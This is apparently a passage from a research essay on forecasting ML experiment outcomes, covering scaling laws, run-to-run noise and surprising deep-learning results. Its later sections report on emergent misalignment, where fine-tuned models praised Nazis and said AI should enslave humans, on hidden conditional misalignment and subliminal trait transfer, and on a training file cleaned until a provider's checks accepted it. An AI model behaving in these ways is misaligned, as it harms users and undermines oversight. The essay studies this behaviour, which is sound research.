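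In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) recovered data from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and found that the paper's formula fitted the data poorly. Their own fit still supported increasing model size and the amount of training text at about the same rate.

### What OpenAI knew about GPT-4 in advance

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful forecast. OpenAI fitted a law of the simple form above to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from that run, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a set of its own internal code. The prediction was very accurate, which is impressive for such a large extrapolation. But companies have little reason to publish forecasts that failed, so one success is weak evidence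 of how often the method works.

The small runs also have to use suitable settings, and the best learning rate usually changes with model size. *Dobb* handled this by fitting a formula to the best rates. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to avoid the change. Each layer of a wider network adds up more numbers, so the same learning rate alters the layer's output more. The proposed method, called muP (maximal update parametrization), adjusts each layer's starting values and learning rate to the network's width so that updates have about the same effect at any width. With the common optimizer Adam, for instance, doubling the width halves the learning rate of the inner layers. A researcher can then tune a narrow model and use the same basic settings for a wide one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with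 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used only 7% as much compute as the large run. The theory covers width and gives less support for transferring settings to longer training or deeper networks.

### When the better small model is the worse large one

Choosing the better of two options requires less precision than predicting a loss, but small runs give the wrong choice if the options' ranking reverses as models grow. *DataDecide* (Magnusson et al., 2025) measured how often this happens by training models on 25 text datasets, at several sizes up to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. In about 80% of pairs of datasets, the one that gave better benchmark scores at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. Rankings of training settings can reverse too, as happened with one of the three pairs of learning rates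 in *Depth Memory*.

An accuracy of 80% is useful for screening. By the bell-curve rule, it corresponds to a correlation of 0.81, so the collection that looks best at the small size would yield about 81% of the gain from the truly best one. The amount of text grew in proportion to model size, so a run with 150 million parameters takes about 2% of the compute of one with a billion. Screening all 25 collections at the small size takes about half the compute of one large run. Chance differences between runs probably caused some of the reversals, and larger models would not have prevented those.

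In theory, fitting a scaling law to each option should reveal in advance whether their ranking will reverse at larger scale. Suppose a second recipe reaches losses of 4.15, 3.51 and 3.14 at 1, 10 and 100 units. It trails the recipe in the worked example by 0.25, 0.11 and then 0.04, and its fitted law puts it slightly ahead at 10,000 units. But Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws, and none chose better than ranking the options at one small size with the same compute. This makes sense if the options are close. In the example, the predicted lead is only about 0.01, and an error of 0.01 in a single small run would shift the forecast by 0.03.

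A small model often picks answers to hard questions almost at random, but the probability it gives to the right answer may still rise with better data. By measuring this probability instead of accuracy, Magnusson and colleagues could order more than 80% of pairs of datasets correctly on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the large model's compute. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that a slight change in the learning rate can reverse which dataset looks better, because the best rate differs between datasets. Using a lower rate in the small runs made their rankings more reliable.

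Some methods help only when models are above a certain size. One researcher interviewed by Forethought said that training on human ratings works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which the benefit grows gradually with size. Mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, might reduce compute by 10% in a small run but be four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A researcher who tested it only at the small size might well decide it wasn't worth using.

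Small experiments can badly underrate the most important changes, because the benefit of those changes may grow with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Removing important innovations from small models one at a time accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain the paper eventually accounted for came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. The benefits of many other innovations depended little on scale, so small tests are not misleading in general.

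### Why an old law does not forecast a new recipe

A scaling law is fitted to one recipe, meaning a particular combination of model design, optimizer and data, and a better recipe has its own E, A and α. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and changes to the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a law fitted to the 2019 recipe would overestimate the compute needed in 2025 by a factor of about 44. Their results are noisier because they measured benchmark scores instead of loss, which is not comparable across models trained on different data.

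An old law is still useful for measuring a new recipe's advantage afterwards. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the company's 2025 law, the old recipe would have needed 10²⁶ to do as well, so the new one is about 3.3 times as efficient. Part of that gain may exist only at the larger scale. If the company tested the new recipe with 2025's compute, 10²⁵ operations, the old one might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, a gain of only 2.5 times.

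OpenAI's own record shows that an old trend can fail badly. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured before any later training such as reinforcement learning. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, 2026, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*), while a later model scored about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

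*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the first line to November would have predicted a further fall of about 0.017, whereas the second line gives 0.117. Standard scaling laws suggest instead that if compute grows by the same factor every year, each year's improvement should be smaller than the last, like the falls of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.18 in the worked example.

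Scaling laws assume that the recipe stays the same, so the break does not mean that they are wrong. *gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and used the compute that had become available in the meantime. This is plausible, and it would make the slow years as unusual as the fast ones. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports a suspicion that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it. OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

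The chart plots loss by date, so it doesn't show whether loss fell because of better recipes or more compute. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted by training compute. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, extra compute would explain the fall, and the old law would have predicted it. If they lay well below that curve, the recipe must have improved, and OpenAI would have needed new small runs with the new recipe to forecast the losses.

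### From loss to abilities

Even a perfect forecast of loss is not enough to predict what a model will be able to do. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes next. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52% as fast as the open weight frontier*, Ivanov (2026) looks at open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, and estimates that their capability at a given loss still rises about half as fast as the capability of the best such models.

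The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but two general indices of capability stayed on theirs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests as an explanation that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Yudkowsky, who expects good reasoners to predict a great deal, commented on OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

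Forecasts of performance on specific tasks have sometimes been accurate. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted how well it would do on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On another task, in which a model must judge a decision without being swayed by how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a further decline. Some other abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which also makes them hard to predict from smaller models.

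In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on predicting task performance in large training runs from small ones. Performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes, such as measuring loss on different text, could completely alter the trend. A good fit for one task therefore may not hold if the laboratory changes its setup.

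In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) had more success by predicting in two steps. They used a "ladder" of small models to predict a large model's loss on the correct answers to a task, then converted that loss into accuracy. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The predictions were within 2 percentage points for both models on four multiple-choice tasks. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, too large to tell most competing recipes apart. The tasks that were harder to predict were often those where a model's score fluctuated between copies saved during training.

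## Run-to-run variation as a limit on prediction

Even someone who knows an experiment's true average result can't predict a single run exactly, because results vary from run to run. This variation also makes a single run an imperfect guide to whether an idea works.

### Why the same experiment gives different results

The seed determines both the starting values of a model's parameters and the order of its training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effect of each on a model with 300 million parameters, using five runs per comparison. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both changed, 0.0076 when only the starting values changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. If the two sources contributed independently, changing both should have given about 0.0105. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern is consistent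 with training amplifying any small difference, so that either source alone causes nearly all the variation. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) likewise found that, with long enough training, changing a single bit of an image classifier's starting parameters made runs differ about as much as changing the seed.

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee identical results. Computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. This is probably why the reruns in *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) differed from the originals by up to 0.0029 in loss, even though they used the same seed, data and settings.

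The evaluation adds more variation, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and its score can change each time the same test is run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests had only 30 questions, so each extra right answer added about 3 points. Scores also depend on which questions are chosen. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. A larger test removes only some of the variation. In the 1,000-question benchmark in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the choice of questions gives a margin of error of 3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

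An AI agent that writes the code for an experiment also has to decide any details the description leaves out. In the check by Bansal and colleagues, 25 of the 66 ideas got exactly the same score with either model's code, and ideas described with exact settings gave the same result whichever model wrote the code. Large differences arose when, for example, one model set its own time limit, stopped before training had finished and submitted trivial predictions. Researchers can reduce this source of variation by describing experiments precisely.

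### Lucky seeds and better models

Much of what researchers know about this variation comes from older work on image classifiers that are small by today's standards. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap that Picard says could get a paper into a selective conference if it came from a new method. But the standard deviation was only 0.23 points, and 10,000 draws from a bell curve that narrow would typically span about 1.8 points, so the best seed did about as well as luck alone would explain. On ImageNet, a much larger set, accuracy varied by about 0.5 points across 50 seeds, although all the runs started from the same pretrained model.

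A seed that scores well on one test does not necessarily produce a better model. Jordan trained a similar classifier 60,000 times and scored each run on two halves of the test images. The best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Across runs, accuracy on the whole test had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but Jordan estimated that this would fall to 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. Most of the variation came from which borderline images each run happened to get right.

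For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan also derived a formula for this kind of luck. The variance of the score is about the error rate divided by twice the number of test questions. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 questions, the standard deviation is √(0.05/20,000), or 0.16 percentage points. Researchers can therefore estimate some of the noise without repeating a run.

In some settings the runs did differ in quality. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large, an early language model, the runs' true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Real differences were also larger when training was very short, or when the test images were unlike the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs.

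Changing only the seed can miss the largest source of variation. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, changed one source at a time on five tasks, with 200 seeds for each. Redrawing the training and test data caused the most variance. The model's starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the data. Automated searches for good settings, such as the learning rate, also gave different results each time, which added about as much variance as the starting weights.

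### Language models and reinforcement learning

Pretraining of small language models is fairly stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Benchmark accuracy was mostly consistent within each size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, with sudden spikes in the loss. But models that differed only in their seed often gave different answers to the same question. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's average score is therefore easier to predict than its answer to a particular question.

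Much less is known about run-to-run variation in large models because repeating their training is so expensive. *SPICE* (2026) used one seed per configuration for this reason and notes that other recent pretraining studies do the same. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests measuring how much the score fluctuates among the last few checkpoints of a single run instead. This avoids repeated training, but it can't show whether another seed would have led to a different final model.

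In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared recipes for training models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters with 4-bit numbers, which are faster to process but less precise. Their recipe's final loss was closer to that of normal training than an earlier recipe's was, by 0.24 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger. Both gains exceeded the variation across three repeated runs of a trillion tokens each. But the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. They name noise as one possible reason.

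Whether noise matters depends on the size of the effect. In *ReScraper* (2026), a 400-million-parameter model averaged 0.154 on a set of benchmarks after training on one version of cleaned web text, and 0.142 after training on another. The standard deviation across five seeds was about 0.004 for each, and every run on the first version scored higher than every run on the second. One run of each would almost certainly have been enough to show which version was better. By contrast, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra training stage on a 3-billion-parameter model, and recall of exact text improved with two of the three seeds but got worse with the third.

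Reinforcement learning results can be just as steady. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent with three seeds and got an average success rate of 47.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points, while the paper's method added 20.8 points. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Even so, two of the larger model's settings scored 61.7% and 61.6%, which is too close to rank with three seeds.

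But averages can mislead when runs either succeed or fail. On the hardest task in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), about 40% of an agent's training runs ended with a score near 0.09 and 60% with a score near 0.80. The average, about 0.52, is far from both. A forecast of a 60% chance of success would be much more useful, though ten seeds are too few to estimate that chance well.

Some of this luck is predictable for someone who can inspect the model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on relations between cities, changing only the seed. The final losses were within 5% of each other, but after further training on a new geometric task, the models' accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The tenth of models with the lowest pretraining loss included only 2 of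 the 15 that generalised best, about as many as a random choice would. The top tenth on a simple test of how the pretrained models represented the cities included 7 of the 15. The task is artificial, but the result shows that differences that look random from a description of the experiment can have a detectable cause in the trained model.

### The highest possible score

Let σ be the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same experiment, and let V be the variance of the ideas' true average effects. Single-run results then have a variance of V + σ². A forecaster who knew every true average could account for only the V part, so R² cannot exceed

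V / (V + σ²)

*Dobb* estimated σ at about 0.003. If the true effects of a set of ideas have a standard deviation of 0.006, the ceiling is 0.8. If discarding the obviously bad ideas lowers the standard deviation to 0.003, the ceiling falls to 0.5, and at 0.0015 it is 0.2. Averaging k runs of each idea raises the ceiling because it divides σ² by k. The formula assumes that researchers compare every idea with the same baseline run. If each idea has its own baseline run, 2σ² replaces σ² in the formula.

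A low R² can therefore come from noisy results as well as bad forecasting. Dividing the measured R² by the ceiling shows how well the forecasts match the true averages. For example, if the ceiling in the test by Bansal and colleagues were 0.8, Claude Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 would mean its predictions accounted for about 61% of the variation in true effects.

Noise can also make the worse of two ideas look better. If their true averages differ by d, one run of each ranks them correctly with probability Φ(d/(σ√2)), where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. The √2 accounts for the noise in both runs.

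| True difference | Right order with one run each | Right order with four runs each | Runs of each needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ/2 | 64% | 76% | 22 |
| σ | 76% | 92% | 6 |
| 2σ | 92% | 99.8% | 2 |

In *Depth Memory*, the learning rates 0.001 and 0.002 gave losses 0.0024 apart. If that is the true difference and σ is 0.003, a single run of each would identify the better rate only 71% of the time. The same formula applies to tests in which forecasters pick the better of two ideas. A forecaster who always picked correctly would still be marked wrong on 36% of the pairs whose true losses differ by σ/2, because the single runs used as the answer key would put those pairs in the wrong order.

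Requiring a large gap before accepting an improvement rules out more false improvements but also more real ones. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated a researcher who runs each method once and accepts only gaps of at least about 2σ, the size of a typical published improvement. The researcher wrongly accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements, defined as those where the better method would win at least three quarters of single-run comparisons. This corresponds to a true difference of about 0.95σ. The formula gives similar error rates, 8% and 77%.

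### When a prediction is better than a run

Because a run is noisy, a prediction can be more accurate than the experiment it would replace. A single run typically differs from the true average by σ. If a forecaster's typical error in predicting that average, τ, is smaller than σ, the prediction is the better estimate.

A researcher who has both a prediction and a result should combine them, giving more weight to the more accurate one:

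estimate = (τ² × measured + σ² × predicted) / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose σ is 0.003 and τ is 0.004. The forecaster predicted a gain of 0.001, and a single run showed a gain of 0.006 over a baseline that the researcher has measured many times. The best estimate gives the measurement a weight of 16/25 and the prediction 9/25, which makes the gain 0.0042. Its typical error is 0.0024, smaller than that of the run or the prediction alone. In general, a prediction provides as much information as σ²/τ² runs. This one is equivalent to a little over half a run, and a prediction with half the error of a run would be equivalent to four runs.

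To use this formula, a researcher has to know σ. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the noise in TasteVal by rerunning 24 experiments nine times each, with a new training seed and fresh scoring every time. The experiments came from four tasks, six from each. From the variation on each task, they calculated how far off a forecaster would be on a single result if they always predicted the true average. This gave the noise floor of 0.211, on a scale where 1 is the average change in score between experiments.

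If the noise follows a bell curve, the average miss is about 0.8σ, so σ is about 0.26 on this scale. The best models' average error of about 0.41 then implies a τ of about 0.44. By this rough calculation, one of their predictions is about a third as informative as a run and should get about a quarter of the weight. It may be somewhat more informative than that, because 0.211 is only a lower limit for the noise floor. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 was given 320 past records but missed by nearly four times σ on average, which makes its predictions less than a tenth as informative as a run.

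Predictions will first become more accurate than single runs where the effects are small compared with the noise. If the true effects vary by less than σ, even a forecaster who predicts the same average gain for every idea will be closer to the truth than a single run of each. But only the runs, though noisy, give any evidence about which idea is best.

The weighting also assumes that the forecaster's errors are unbiased and unrelated to the noise in the run. Asking the same forecaster again may only repeat its mistake, whereas noise gradually cancels over repeated runs. And when a result is too different from the prediction, a researcher should abandon the prediction rather than average the two. For example, when Agrusa and colleagues used 4-bit numbers in every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after 300 billion tokens.

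### Choosing the best of several noisy results

The more ideas a researcher tests, the more likely it is that the best result was lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied it in AI models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored higher on a small test. When the test had 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than the models' accuracy on questions set aside. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

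The remedy is to apply the weighting formula with the average of all the candidates in place of a prediction. If the candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of s and each measurement has an error of e, the researcher keeps only a share s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's lead over that average. With corrections of this kind, Hu and Tang brought the winners' average lead to within 0.6 points of its value on the questions kept aside. Without correction, it was 5.0 points off when the test had 16 questions. Over whole loops, however, a rule based on similar calculations gave final results no better than those from keeping whichever version scored higher.

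Measuring the noise at the start of a project, as the strongest human experts in TasteVal did, still prevents many false conclusions. If they knew the baseline's average well, their rule of ignoring gains smaller than the noise would let through about 16% of changes that do nothing, compared with about half for a researcher who accepts every apparent gain. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated runs. It did put several training runs into one experiment, but these tested different changes, so they didn't show how much identical runs vary.

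An estimate of the noise σ is typically off by about a third after five baseline runs and by about a quarter after ten. A laboratory can reuse the same estimate for many comparisons, but only while the model and training procedure stay similar. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, for instance, the smaller model's results varied more than the larger one's, so a σ measured on a small model may be too high for a large one.

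## Deep learning results that surprised experts

Some findings in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) differed from what researchers expected by far more than run-to-run variation could explain. If important findings are often like this, a laboratory that skips experiments whose results seem predictable may miss them. Nobody knows how often such surprises happen, because researchers rarely write down what they expect before they see a result. For most of the famous surprises, the only evidence of what researchers expected is textbook theory, common practice, or their later recollections.

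### Networks that memorise noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, so a picture of a frog might be labelled as a truck, and changed nothing else about the training. The networks learned the random labels perfectly. On new images they were wrong 90% of the time, the same as guessing among the ten classes.

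Networks trained on images with random labels reached close to zero error on those images, and the same networks do well on new images when the labels are real. The usual explanation for their success on new images was that their design, or techniques that discourage complicated solutions (regularization), kept them to simple patterns. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this explanation predicts high training error on random labels, because a network limited to simple patterns could not fit them.

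This expectation comes from theory, not from anyone's recorded forecast. The networks had far more parameters than there were training images, so an expert might well have predicted that they could memorise random labels. It was harder to foresee that the same training procedure could both memorise noise and learn patterns that hold for new images. Later results were no easier to guess. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training a network on random labels first can either help or hinder it on its next task.

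### Double descent

Statistics textbooks taught that adding parameters to a model first lowers its error on new data and then raises it, as the model starts to fit noise. In double descent, the error rises until the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly, then falls again as it gains more. *What causes the test error?* (2020) traces the term "double descent" to a 2019 paper by Belkin and colleagues. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) explains that the error can also peak and fall again as training continues or the amount of data grows.

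An example with one training point shows why extra parameters can help. Suppose the point's label is too high by 1. A model with one parameter multiplies a single feature by a weight. If that feature is 0.1 for the training point, the weight has to be 10 too high to fit the label, and the prediction for a new point whose feature is 1 will be off by 10. A model with 100 features of about size 1 can spread the error over 100 weights, so each is off by only about 0.01. The resulting errors on a new point mostly cancel, leaving about 0.1. This works if training finds the smallest weights that fit, as it does in simple linear models.

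The forum post *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* called double descent one of the most surprising recent results in machine learning. Experiments from 1989 onwards had already shown it in simple classifiers, and early theory had explained it there (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020, *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*). A forecaster who had read this earlier work could have predicted at least part of the 2019 result.

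*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) explains why most statisticians never came across double descent. Early work usually tested a model with new labels at the same inputs it was trained on. Every model that fits the training labels perfectly makes the same predictions at those inputs, so adding parameters can't reduce the error there. In linear regression, the right amount of regularization, another standard method, also removes the peak in test error.

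### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic, such as division where the numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. A network soon memorised the entries it was trained on but did no better than chance on the rest. In some runs, it then learned to fill in the remaining entries after about a thousand times as much training as it had needed to memorise the first ones. The researchers called this grokking.

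The evidence for what researchers expected is the common practice of stopping a run once its score on new examples stops improving, because further training tends to waste compute or make the score worse. By the usual account, the team discovered grokking because someone accidentally left a run going. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had learned clock-style addition and found that it had been developing a trigonometric method for some time before its score jumped. Someone might therefore have been able to predict the jump by inspecting the network, but not from its scores alone.

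### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence of what researchers expected concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without telling them. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice, praised Nazis and said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the code in the training examples was secure, and mostly disappeared when the users in them had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

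Before publishing, the team hid its real results in a long list of possible ones and asked other researchers how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler, according to a post by the team's leader, Owain Evans, quoted in thezvi's *On Emergent Misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey as pre-registered, meaning that the team committed to its design in advance.

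Hiding the real results kept respondents from adjusting their answers to fit what had happened. But they rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so the survey can't show whether they would have put the chance of the result at 1% or 20%. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans called it "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the result.

Even Yudkowsky said, "I wouldn't have called this outcome." His surprise is evidence of how well people can predict results today, but not of how well the much better thinkers he has in mind could.

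Soligo and colleagues later offered an explanation. A model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow setting, but becoming bad in general fits the training examples better and is more stable. Other results complicate this explanation. *Position* (2026) trained models on harmless but odd preferences, such as bad taste in art, and about 5% of their coherent answers still counted as misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length and disappeared when the lengths were made equal. A forecaster who predicted the original result by reasoning about good and evil characters might still have got these other results wrong.

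### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model is told to love owls and then writes thousands of sequences of numbers. Researchers remove anything that is not a number and train a "student" model on the rest. The student comes to prefer owls too, about 60% of the time in one experiment discussed in the 80,000 Hours interview. The effect is much weaker or absent unless both models come from the same original model. Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers beforehand, so the evidence that the result was unexpected comes from people's reactions afterwards.

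Some algebra helps explain the result. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the original model's by a small shift d, and the student starts as a copy of the original. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into the change in outputs on the training prompts. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of that direction with d is |Jd|², which is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, even if the prompts have nothing to do with owls.

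But the algebra doesn't predict how strongly the student will come to favour owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of the addition. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it did so in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When the instructions in both training and testing called the model ChatGPT instead of Qwen, it mentioned wolves in 98% of answers at rank 8.

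The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters, so they conclude that it is an artefact of LoRA. Their conclusion is convincing for the open models they tested. They could not check OpenAI's models, in which the effect is more reliable, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning. Even a forecaster with the right theory might not have predicted whether a particular run would show the effect.

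### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by reinforcement learning with random rewards. The model's score on a set of 500 problems rose by about 21 percentage points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24 points, and rewarding correct ones raised it by 29. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the obvious forecast was a gain of about zero, though no survey recorded what people expected.

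That forecast would have been roughly right for other families of models, such as Llama, which gained little or even got worse. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to what Qwen had already learned. Qwen often solved problems by writing out code, which worked well for it, and a quirk of the training algorithm strengthened whatever the model already tended to do. Wu and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that Qwen had probably seen the test before, because when given the first 60% of a test question, it could complete the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped consistently. Outsiders did not predict these results, though someone who knew exactly what was in Qwen's training data might have.

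### Wrong direction, wrong size and questions nobody asked

These results upset expectations in different ways.

| Result | Evidence of what people expected | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting random labels | Theory of why networks generalise | Direction |
| Double descent | Textbook curve | Direction |
| Gains from random rewards | No record, but the rewards carry no information | Size |
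| Grokking | Habit of stopping runs that no longer improve | Nobody asked |
| Emergent misalignment | Survey before publication | Nobody asked, and the answer surprised those who were later asked |
| Subliminal learning | Reactions afterwards | Nobody asked |

Errors in the predicted direction or size of an effect are a manageable problem for skipping experiments. A well-calibrated forecaster will be less confident where the theory is weak. Errors of size can also be systematic, and a laboratory that knows about a systematic error can allow for it. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 understated the largest changes in the test by Bansal and colleagues.

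Questions that nobody has asked are harder to handle, because there is no forecast to show that an experiment is worth running. For example, Betley recounts in *Finding emergent misalignment* that his experiment was meant to test whether a model trained to write insecure code knows that it does so. The team had already found that models can often describe behaviour they have learned, so a good forecaster could have correctly predicted "yes" with some confidence and recommended skipping the experiment. The team would then have missed emergent misalignment.

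Even after running the experiment, Betley could easily have missed the result. OpenAI's checks rejected the training file, and he had to clean it until it passed. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, the effect would have been too weak to notice. He then asked the model how aligned it was with human values, and he still doesn't know why he asked. A colleague suggested testing whether the model really was misaligned. The question that finally showed it was, in its published wording, gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have had about a 40% chance of seeing one.

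This luck weakens the case for running experiments as well as the case for skipping them. If discoveries depend on someone thinking of an odd question, a better thinker might make more discoveries with fewer experiments. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* provides some evidence on whether AI models would propose the right experiments. It showed seven models the main finding of each of four safety papers and let them propose up to 64 follow-up experiments. A proposal counted if it matched an experiment the researchers had run, regardless of the result the model predicted.

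Together, the models thought of all 8 experiments in one paper and 10 of 12 in another, but only 2 of 7 in a paper on "conditional misalignment". That paper found that common remedies for emergent misalignment often hide it instead of removing it. Evans gives the example of a model trained on normal recipes mixed with some poisonous fish recipes. It seemed harmless until someone mentioned the sea. When asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

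Five of the seven experiments concerned the same remedy, so the models' low score largely reflects one missed idea. The sample is also only four papers, and a model may propose good experiments that the researchers didn't run. Still, the models were much better at proposing the expected checks for one paper than the less obvious direction taken in another.

Anthropic trains some models for internal use to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it can measure how dangerous they could be. According to Evans, these models turned out in 2026 to be somewhat misaligned themselves, which Anthropic had not intended or realised. Emergent misalignment was already well known, so a forecaster asked about these models might well have predicted the problem, but apparently nobody had asked while staff were using them.

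### Whether the surprises were predictable after all

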